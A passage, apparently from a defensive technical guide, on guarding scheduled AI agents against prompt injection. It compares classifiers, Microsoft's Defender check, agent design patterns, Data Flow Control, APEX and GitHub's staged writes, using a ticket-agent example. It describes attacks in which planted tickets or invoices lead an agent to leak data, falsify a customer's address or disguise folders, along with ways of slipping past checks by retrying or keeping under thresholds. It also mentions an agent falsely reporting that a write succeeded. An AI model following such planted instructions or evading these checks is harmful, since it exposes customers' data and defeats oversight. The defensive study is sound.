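The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases. If the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from coding sessions, so the rate for customer records may differ. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Scheduled runs might produce fewer of these errors, since a saved prompt doesn't count as consent.

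Errors may also cluster. If the classifier blocked harmless actions at random 0.4% of the time, it would almost never block three in a row. But if it consistently mistook credits for unauthorised spending, three customers asking for credits could halt the 3 a.m. run until morning.

A blocked agent can try again, so a harmful action may also have several chances to get through. If the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks an action once is likely to block it again, and Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block.

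Later tests gave better results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to paid testers, most of whom had approved them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

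In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it appears, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models without auto mode. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give a better idea of what automatic review can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 69%.

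Anthropic produced or commissioned all of these figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with much worse results, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The account is second-hand and the test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is weak evidence about auto mode today. It suggests error rates depend heavily on the actions tested, so a company would do better to measure them on its own tasks.

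### Microsoft's check before each tool call

Before a Copilot Studio agent uses a tool, a topic (a prepared conversation flow) or a knowledge source, the service can send the planned step to Microsoft Defender, a security product, which allows or blocks it.

In Microsoft's example, a finance agent starts whenever an email arrives at an invoice address, records the payment details and replies to the sender. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge for unrelated confidential information and email it back. The agent adds the search to its plan, but Defender blocks the search before it runs. Defender also records the block and alerts the security team, so the team learns of the attack sooner even though nobody was watching the run.

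Microsoft and Anthropic made opposite choices about context. Defender receives the results of earlier steps and information from the email that started the run, so it could detect that a search is unrelated to processing an invoice, or that a new address doesn't match the ticket. Anthropic's classifier lacks that information but is less exposed to hostile text. Any check that relies on a model can be fooled. Microsoft's account doesn't explain how Defender reaches its decisions and gives no error rates, so customers can't estimate from it how many harmful actions would get through.

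### Designs that limit what outside text can change

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, don't try to recognise hostile text. They start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs:

- **Action selector:** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results.
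- **Plan, then execute:** The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside data.
- **Map and reduce:** An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A separate step combines the answers.
- **Dual model:** One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside data. Another reads the data but has no tools. Ordinary software carries values between them without showing them to the planner.
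- **Code, then execute:** The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives, and the program calls tools and isolated models.
- **Context minimisation:** The system removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original request, before the model writes its reply.

One case study is an agent that answers questions from SQL databases, such as how salaries are distributed in a department. In the usual design, the model writes a query, reads the rows and decides whether to write another, so anyone who can put text in the database can try to steer the model. In the safer design, the model writes the query and the analysis code, ordinary software runs both, and the rows never return to the model.

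Text planted in the database then cannot influence a model, but the agent can no longer examine an answer and realise that it needs another query. The person asking the question can still try to misuse the agent, and the generated code still needs a sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also considered asking the user to approve every data transfer, but found this impractical because the number of approval requests grows with each query and each round of the agent's work.

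A fixed plan can still allow harmful actions. If a user tells an agent to email today's schedule to her boss, text in the calendar can't make the agent send another email, but it can change the content of the one she requested. If the ticket agent plans to update customers and then post a summary, a planted ticket might still influence which customers it updates.

The map-and-reduce design would protect the "likely to cancel" mark better. An isolated model processes one ticket and outputs yes or no, and ordinary code applies the result to that ticket's account. A planted ticket can then cause only one wrong mark instead of 50, so corrupting 3,600 accounts would take at least 3,600 tickets. But because no model processes the tickets together, the company loses a useful way to detect that ten unhappy customers are describing the same fault.

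A postal address doesn't fit into a yes-or-no answer. With the dual-model design, the isolated model could extract the address and ordinary software could write it to the account on the ticket. An outsider couldn't redirect the change to another account or start a different tool, but the software would still write the false address to customer 4182's account.

### Data Flow Control inside a database

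In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), the database controls which rows may contribute to a result, not just which tables an account can use. The method, called Data Flow Control, relies on provenance, a record of the input rows behind each output row. If value v contributed to output row o, the paper writes v ⤳ o. Its rule against prompt injection is:

∀o ∈ Q(D), ∀v ∈ D: (v ⤳ o) ⇒ ¬Unsanitized(v)

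One rule allows a database query result into the model's prompt only if every value it depends on has passed a cleaning check. Rows written by users or agents are marked as unsanitised until a person or program checks them and changes the mark. The database leaves out any result that depends on an unsanitised row.

The ticket agent couldn't work under this rule, because every new ticket is unsanitised and the database would return none of them. The company would need a program to sanitise the tickets first, and the rule would then be only as reliable as that program.

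Other rules suit the agent better. One lets a public user see a statistic only if at least three people contributed to it. The ticket company could apply the same rule to its chat summaries, so that a total can't reveal a single customer's legal complaint. Another rule allows a user's status to change only from "Created" to "Verified". The company could let the agent change an account from "active" to "likely to cancel" but never to "closed". A rule that only checks for permitted values would accept "closed" if other programs legitimately use it.

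A company also has to choose what happens when an action breaks a rule. The database can stop the whole query with an error, or skip the offending rows and process the rest. Skipping rows is convenient for a report, but it can cause the silent failures described earlier when the query writes data.

Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. *Data Flow Control* (2026) cites slowdowns from 20% to 10,000-fold for methods that record full provenance. Its own software rewrites each query so that the database checks the policy as it runs the query. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports almost no added time on a standard set of test queries across five database systems, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server.

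The harder problem is that a model carries data from one query to the next. *Environment Steering* (2026) explains that Data Flow Control protects single queries with explicit inputs and outputs, but doesn't by itself cover runs with several steps or text that a model has transformed. When the ticket agent reads an address in one query and types it into another, the database receives plain text with no connection to the ticket it came from.

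The company could preserve the connection by making the agent copy the address from a stored ticket into the customer table without retyping it. This would require a web form with a separate field for the address. The database could then check that the ticket and the record belong to the same customer, and that the customer was logged in when submitting the form. These checks would stop the stranger who merely used customer 4182's name, but they would also reject a genuine customer who sent an ordinary email and accept anyone who had stolen the customer's password.

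### APEX

*APEX* (October 2026) applies a similar idea to runs with many steps. Before the agent reads any outside text, the system turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and how the agent may obtain each argument. For the ticket agent, the contract might allow a change to the "likely to cancel" mark only if the customer number comes from the ticket's record and the mark reflects the ticket's contents. It might also allow one message to the company's chat channel.

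When the agent proposes an action, APEX traces each argument back through the contract and reconstructs it from the records of earlier tool calls. It rejects an email to an outsider because the contract contains no such action, and a change to another customer's account because the number doesn't match the ticket.

APEX also places markers in outside content where legitimate work would never carry them into an action. If a marker turns up in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the task didn't permit. After blocking an action, APEX tries to repair it or gives the remaining work to a new agent that hasn't read the suspect content. If the same problem recurs, APEX stops trying.

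The researchers tested APEX on six benchmarks, mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the rates for four of them, first without any defence and then with APEX.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (tools) | 17.0% / 0% | 88.7% / 86.6% | 73.8% / 80.3% |
| ASB-OPI (tools) | 59.8% / 0% | 88.2% / 90.2% | 71.2% / 85.1% |
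| MCPTox (MCP servers) | 36.2% / 0% | 69.2% / 66.7% | 41.3% / 75.5% |
| SkillInject (skills) | 28.9% / 0.56% | 82.2% / 81.1% | 83.3% / 78.9% |

No attacks succeeded on the other two benchmarks either. Attacks adapted to the defence also failed in three further tests, each on part of a benchmark. When nobody attacked, APEX lowered the task completion rate on these benchmarks by at most 2.5 percentage points.

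Some of the other defences were much more restrictive. On AgentDojo, a filter that leaves the agent only the tools it expects to need cut the attack success rate to 0.16%, but the agent completed only 21.7% of tasks when no attack was present. CaMeL, which uses the code-then-execute design, completed 76.3% of those tasks, and 1.1% of attacks succeeded. On ASB-OPI, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, so even a principled design can perform differently between tests.

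APEX works only if the contract reflects the user's request, the records of tool calls are accurate, and every consequential action goes through an interface that the system controls. When several values satisfy the contract, APEX also relies on a model to choose the correct one. *APEX* excludes harm that the user has in effect authorised, for example when the user asks for a reply to an email and the attacker controls only what the reply says.

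Customer 4182's false address falls under this exclusion. If the contract allows the agent to take new addresses from tickets, APEX will accept one from a stranger's ticket. A saved prompt that told the agent to do whatever each ticket requested would cause a bigger problem, because no contract could specify the permitted actions in advance.

Scheduled tasks may suit APEX better than chat sessions do. The ticket agent's saved prompt is the same every hour, so a person could check its contract once and reuse it in every run. The paper doesn't test this arrangement, and it leaves long tasks to future work.

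### Choosing between the three

| Gate | What it guarantees | What it misses | What useful work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No forbidden action takes effect, provided every action passes through the gate | Harmful use of permitted actions | Legitimate requests that the rules' author didn't foresee |
| Classifiers | No guarantee for any particular action, only an error rate measured in tests | Some harmful actions, especially those that resemble authorised work | Occasional harmless actions that are difficult to predict |
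| Data-flow checks | Information from a forbidden source can't affect a protected action, provided the system can trace it or the contract is correct | False information from a permitted source | Tasks in which outside text should determine what the agent does next |

Fixed rules work best when a company can describe the dangerous action in advance. The ticket agent never needs to delete a table, so the company has no reason to accept even a small chance that a classifier will allow a deletion. Rules are harder to write for a free-text summary, but a classifier might recognise that a sentence reveals a customer's legal complaint.

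Data-flow checks require the most preparation, because the company has to decide which sources may affect each action. That effort makes sense for the "likely to cancel" mark, which the agent changes in the same way up to 1,200 times a day, but less so for an assistant that gets a different request every hour.

Using the gates together reduces the number of harmful actions that any one of them has to catch. Suppose 40 of the 50 harmful actions in the earlier example involve a forbidden tool, a forbidden destination or the wrong customer. The fixed rules stop those 40, leaving ten for the classifier to catch. At a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would let through fewer than two harmful actions instead of eight or nine. But the remaining ten, such as a false address in a properly completed ticket, most resemble ordinary work, so the classifier may miss far more than 17% of them.

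## Holding writes back until they are checked

Rules and classifiers usually check one action at a time, while the agent is still working. A company can also let the agent finish, collect its proposed changes, and check them together before any reach the customer table. A separate process with its own permissions then applies these changes, which are called staged writes.

The separate permissions matter as much as the wait, because a planted ticket can make a ticket agent with write access to the customer table skip the proposal and write directly. If only the other process has that access, a hijacked agent can do no more than make bad proposals. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* recommends the same split for agent workflows, with read permissions for the agent and a separate output system for writes.

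GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (working draft, 1 October 2026) explains the choice to hold writes back until they are checked. An agent that can't write at all can only give advice, a person who approves every write becomes a bottleneck, and broad write permissions carry too much risk.

### How GitHub stages an agent's writes

Each run of GitHub Agentic Workflows, the feature in the GitLost demonstration, has seven steps. Most are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result.

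| Step | What happens | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent works with read-only access to GitHub | Fixed permissions |
| 2 | Other containers hold the secrets and make authenticated requests for the agent | Fixed configuration |
| 3 | The agent's proposed writes go into a file | A fixed format check |
| 4 | Software removes credentials it recognises from the output | Fixed rules |
| 5 | A second agent looks for threats in the proposals | A model, by default |
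| 6 | The write job checks limits and destinations and cleans the text | Fixed rules |
| 7 | The write job makes the changes | Ordinary software |

The agent runs in its own container, which is an isolated environment for running a program, and a firewall limits which sites the agent can reach. A proxy in a second container adds the key for the model service to the agent's requests, and a gateway in a third keeps the keys for MCP servers. A hijacked agent therefore can't copy the model key, but GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to authenticate code already running in the agent's container.

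To post a comment, the agent calls a tool as usual. The tool checks the format, adds the request to the file and returns an acknowledgement. According to GitHub Next, the acknowledgement confirms only that the tool recorded the request. An agent that then reports "I have updated the issue" may be wrong, because a later step can still reject the update.

The workflow's owner chooses which kinds of write the agent may propose and how many of each. The default is one new issue and one comment per run. If the owner allows three new issues and the agent proposes four, the write job rejects all four, because creating only some of them could leave the work inconsistent. The write job also passes on only the fields that the owner's configuration or the tool's format declares, so a proposal can't carry extra settings into the privileged job.

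Cleaning removes invisible characters and links to sites outside an allowed list. It also disables commands at the start of a comment and mentions of people the agent isn't allowed to notify, so that the comment doesn't trigger another bot or send unwanted alerts. Cleaning doesn't change what the text says, so false statements and private information written in plain words still get through.

The threat check in step 5 does consider meaning. A separate job with no write access gives a model the proposals, any code changes and the workflow's original prompt. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model reports whether it found a prompt injection, a leaked secret or malicious code. Any of these findings, or a failure of the check itself, stops every write in the run. If there is a less serious warning, the write goes ahead, but a person must review it before merging.

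By default, the check uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, so text that misled the agent might also mislead the check, particularly since the check comes before the final cleaning. Owners can choose another engine or add ordinary security scanners. GitHub's description gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how much protection this step adds. A separate fixed rule covers sensitive files, such as those listing a project's software dependencies. Depending on the setting, the software blocks a change to these files or asks a person to review it.

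Changes can pass these steps without a person's approval. The current documentation states that some outputs publish content or merge pull requests automatically, although InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems* (2026) reports that all changes are subject to approval before they take effect. An owner who wants a person to decide can put the write job in a protected environment, a GitHub setting that can require a named reviewer or a waiting period before the job gets its credentials.

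Attackers can also target the process that applies the changes, and GitHub added one such threat to its specification in late September. The agent can write files in its workspace, and the process that later publishes code from there holds a powerful token. A hijacked agent could disguise a folder as a different repository so that the process misidentifies it. GitHub now requires the process to consult a list of repositories made before the run, to check each destination against the owner's allowed list, and to run nothing from a folder while identifying it. The same caution applies to any staging area, because its contents come from an agent that may be following a stranger's instructions.

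### Carrying the design over to a database

GitHub's built-in outputs cover issues, pull requests and records in services such as Jira, but not database rows. The ticket company could write a custom job that receives the agent's proposals and applies them to the customer table. It could also build the separation into the database in one of two ways.

A staging table is an ordinary table that holds proposed changes. Each row lists a ticket, a customer, a field, the old value and the new one. The agent's account can read customer records and add rows to the staging table, but it can't change the customer table or edit a proposal it has already made. A merge program with its own account checks the proposals and applies those that pass.

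A branch is a separate working copy of the database, which some systems create quickly by storing only the differences from the original. The agent can change rows on its branch, read the results and correct its mistakes, which a staging table doesn't allow. If it drops every table, the company can delete the branch. This protects the live database only if the agent has no credentials for it. The agent in the July 2026 deletion had those credentials.

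Branches suit complicated jobs, such as reorganising several tables, but they are harder to merge. The live database keeps changing while the agent works, so the company can't replace it with the branch and has to identify and apply only the agent's changes. A branch may also contain a full copy of the customers' data, which the company has to protect and eventually delete. For 50 separate changes to customer records, a staging table is enough.

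With either method, the merge program can produce a preview that lists each affected row with its old and new values. Like the list of memory changes, the preview should come from software, not from the agent. GitHub has a similar staged mode, which shows what would have been written but writes nothing. It is meant for testing a workflow. When the owner turns it off, the next run makes new proposals, which may differ from the ones she saw.

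It is better to store the agent's proposals as ordinary rows and open a transaction only when the merge program is ready, so that the transaction lasts less than a second. If the agent instead made its changes inside a transaction and left them uncommitted until somebody approved them, the transaction would typically keep the changed rows locked. A colleague who tried to update one of those customers at 8 a.m. would have to wait for the manager to arrive at nine.

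### Fifty proposed rows

Suppose the ticket company moves to a staging table. It also stops sending every address change to the support manager and has her decide only large changes. At 3 a.m. the agent proposes 50 rows, made up of 48 "likely to cancel" marks, one $20 credit and one new address. The address is the stranger's, for customer 4182. The merge program applies these rules:

1. If the batch has more than 50 rows, reject all of it.
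2. Accept changes to three fields only, and accept no empty values. Deletion is not an option.
3. Check that each customer number matches the account on the ticket.
4. Send large changes to the manager. Every credit counts as large, and so do all new addresses in a batch with more than three of them.
5. Set aside any row whose customer record has changed since the agent read it.
6. Apply the remaining rows together in one transaction.

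The program holds the credit for the manager to review. The other 49 rows pass, and the program merges them at 3:05. Before committing, it compares the number of rows the database reports as changed with the expected 49, and undoes the whole merge if they differ. This catches the silent failures that Kalumin and Deshpande found in SQL written by models.

The rules stop every attempt at mass damage in the table below, but not the false address.

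| What a hijacked run tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the customer table directly | The database refuses, because the agent's account has no right to do so |
| Propose the deletion of every customer | The staging table has no way to record a deletion |
| Empty 50 address fields | The merge program rejects the empty values |
| Give 50 customers the same new address | The changes wait for the manager |
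| Give customer 4182 one false address | The merge program applies it |

The false address passes because it looks like a legitimate update, with one change to a permitted field, requested in a ticket under the right customer's number. GitHub acknowledges the same gap in its own design, since an agent can stay within its limits and still produce plausible but inappropriate content.

An attacker can also stay just under the threshold. Three false addresses an hour add up to 72 a day, or 216 if detection takes three days, and none of them reaches the manager. GitHub's limits have the same weakness because they count each run separately. The merge program handles every batch, so it can also keep a daily total. If it sent all address changes after the first 20 each day to the manager, the attacker could make at most 60 in three days without her review.

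Rejecting a whole batch can discard legitimate changes. In an outage that brings 80 complaints, the first rule would discard all 80 marks, not just the last 30. An outsider could also block 50 legitimate changes with a ticket that tricks the agent into proposing one row too many. Accepting only the first 50 rows would let a hijacked agent decide which ones come first. The company could instead alert someone and have the agent process the tickets again in smaller groups.

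Staging can catch the false address without taking any of the manager's time. The merge program can hold each new address for a day and send a notice to the phone number or email address already on file. If customer 4182 replies that she hasn't moved, the program drops the proposal. This check fails if the stranger controls the customer's mailbox or if she doesn't read the notice. Customers who really have moved may also have a parcel sent to their old home during the hold.

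### What the wait costs

Each hour of delay gives other people more time to change the same records. At the earlier figures of 200,000 customers and 2,000 good changes a day, a given record has a 1% chance of changing each day. For a batch of 50 that waits t days, the expected number of outdated rows is therefore

50 × 0.01 × t = t / 2

The table applies this to 24 batches a day and assumes that five of the daily proposals are credits. It uses the decision times that Hossain and colleagues measured, with short prompts for full reviews and detailed prompts for credits.

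| Arrangement | Average wait | Manager's time per day | Outdated proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program merges every batch | 5 minutes | None | About one a month |
| The program merges most rows, and the manager decides on credits once a day | 5 minutes, or 12 hours for credits | About 3 minutes | About two a month |
| The manager reviews every row once a day | 12 hours | Almost 5.5 hours | 6 a day |
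| The manager reviews every row at the pace of the Aspire documentation drafts | 44.8 hours | Almost 5.5 hours | 22 a day |

Like the earlier repair estimate, these numbers are based on an even spread of changes across customers. With a version check like the one described for approvals, an outdated proposal means repeating some work but does no damage. GitHub takes a similar precaution with code reviews by attaching the agent's review to the version of the code that the agent read, even if someone has since added a newer one.

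Waiting proposals can also conflict with each other. If Monday's batch is still in the staging table on Tuesday, Tuesday's run reads the old customer records and may propose the same changes again. The agent needs to see which tickets already have a proposal. GitHub lets owners set up a queue for its own write jobs so that two jobs don't work on the same issues or pull requests at once.

An old proposal can also be applied after a failure. If the threat check blocks a run's output by mistake, a GitHub administrator or maintainer can replay it, and the software applies the output as if the original run had succeeded. This recovers legitimate work, but the data may have changed since the original run. If the first attempt partly succeeded, a replay could also post a comment twice, because GitHub doesn't treat posting a new comment as safe to repeat. For database changes, the merge program can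 avoid duplicates by recording each proposal's number in the same transaction as the change and skipping any proposal whose number is already recorded.

### Undoing a merge

Some errors will pass the checks, so the merge program should keep a history of every row it changes, with the old value, the new value, the time and the run that proposed the change. A company that finds a bad run can then reverse only that run's changes, without restoring a backup. The agent must have no access to this history.

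Suppose all 3,600 rows the agent changed in three days are wrong. A program can restore the old value in every row that hasn't changed since the agent's write. On average, 1.5 days have passed since each false write, so about 1.5% of the rows, or 54, will have a later change. A person needs to check those, which takes about 4.5 hours at five minutes each. The earlier method, which copied old values from a backup, left 126 rows to check because a person also had to review rows with good changes made between the backup and the false write.

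Keeping a history of database changes also has drawbacks. The history still contains customers' old addresses after they have moved, so the company needs to set a date for deleting them. It also covers only the database, so restoring an old balance doesn't recover a false $20 credit that a customer has already spent.

Undoing a merge also doesn't correct copies of the data. Reversing the 3:05 merge at nine corrects the customer table but not the label that the warehouse printed at six. The company could set the warehouse program to hold parcels for any address that changed in the past day. But each program that reads the table would need its own rule, so it is better to catch a bad proposal before it is merged than to reverse it afterwards.

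### Messages and permitted comments

A sent message can't be undone, so the company should apply reversible changes first and send messages last. GitHub supports this order by letting an agent mark one output as dependent on another. For example, a comment announcing an issue's new status goes out only if the status change succeeded. If a later step fails, however, the software doesn't reverse the steps that already worked.

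The chat summary should also be checked before it is posted. At 3 a.m. the agent may write that it gave a customer a credit that is still waiting for the manager's approval. If she refuses it at nine, 200 people may already have read that it went through. The summary is more reliable if software writes it from the merge program's log, with separate counts of the changes applied, held and rejected.

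Even perfect staging of database writes doesn't prevent leaks. In GitLost, the agent had no write access, but it published a private file through a comment that the workflow permitted. Neither the limits nor the cleaning would stop such a comment. Some workflows use a warn mode, which blocks flagged merges and new labels but still posts flagged comments with a caution added, so any private text in those comments is exposed.

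Stopping such a leak requires a rule that connects what an agent has read with where it may write. GitHub Next describes one based on secrecy labels. Let Sₐ be the agent's set of labels and Sᵣ the set attached to a resource, such as a file or an issue:

reading is allowed only if Sᵣ ⊆ Sₐ

writing is allowed only if Sₐ ⊆ Sᵣ

An agent that is allowed to read a private repository has the label "private". A public issue doesn't have that label, so the second condition fails and a small program called a reference monitor blocks any comment the agent tries to post there, even a harmless one. An owner who needs to automate both reading private repositories and posting public comments would have to use two separate agents, as in the split between private and public tasks described earlier.

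The same monitor also applies an integrity rule that lets an agent write only to places that require no more trust than the agent has. An agent that reads strangers' tickets couldn't write to the customer table, but it could write to a staging table that everyone treats as untrusted. The merge program would then be the only route from the staging table to the customer table.

Version 1.29.7 of GitHub's specification, dated 29 September, added the exposure of private data in public places to its list of threats. If a workflow can process private data, the software must restrict writes to public places unless the owner explicitly opts out, and a strict mode forbids opting out. This requirement appears to cover a workflow like the one in GitLost, but it is part of a draft, and GitHub reports no test of it against such an attack.

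### When a draft is enough

Some products already have a place to hold proposed changes. GitHub, for example, creates an agent's pull requests as drafts by default. A reviewer can see exactly which lines would change, automatic tests can run, and the project's main code stays unchanged until someone merges the pull request. For code or documentation, this provides most of what a staging table and a preview would.

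A draft is enough protection if nothing acts on it before a person does, it exposes no private data, and the work can wait. Documentation often meets all three conditions. But a draft pull request in a public repository is public, so it protects the code without keeping what the agent wrote confidential. GitHub also offers merging pull requests as an experimental output, and an agent with that ability can turn its own draft into a finished change unless a separate rule requires a reviewer.

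Draft messages work similarly. The ticket agent could write a reply to each customer and leave it in the support team's drafts folder. An employee who was going to answer the ticket anyway reads, corrects and sends the draft, so the check adds little work. The agent should have permission to create drafts but not to send them, and no timer should send them automatically.

Drafts are a poor fit for the "likely to cancel" marks, which nobody would otherwise have written by hand. The company can let the merge program accept or reject those marks and rely on the row history. An address change should stay in the staging table until the customer or an employee has confirmed it, because a parcel may leave before anyone notices a mistake.
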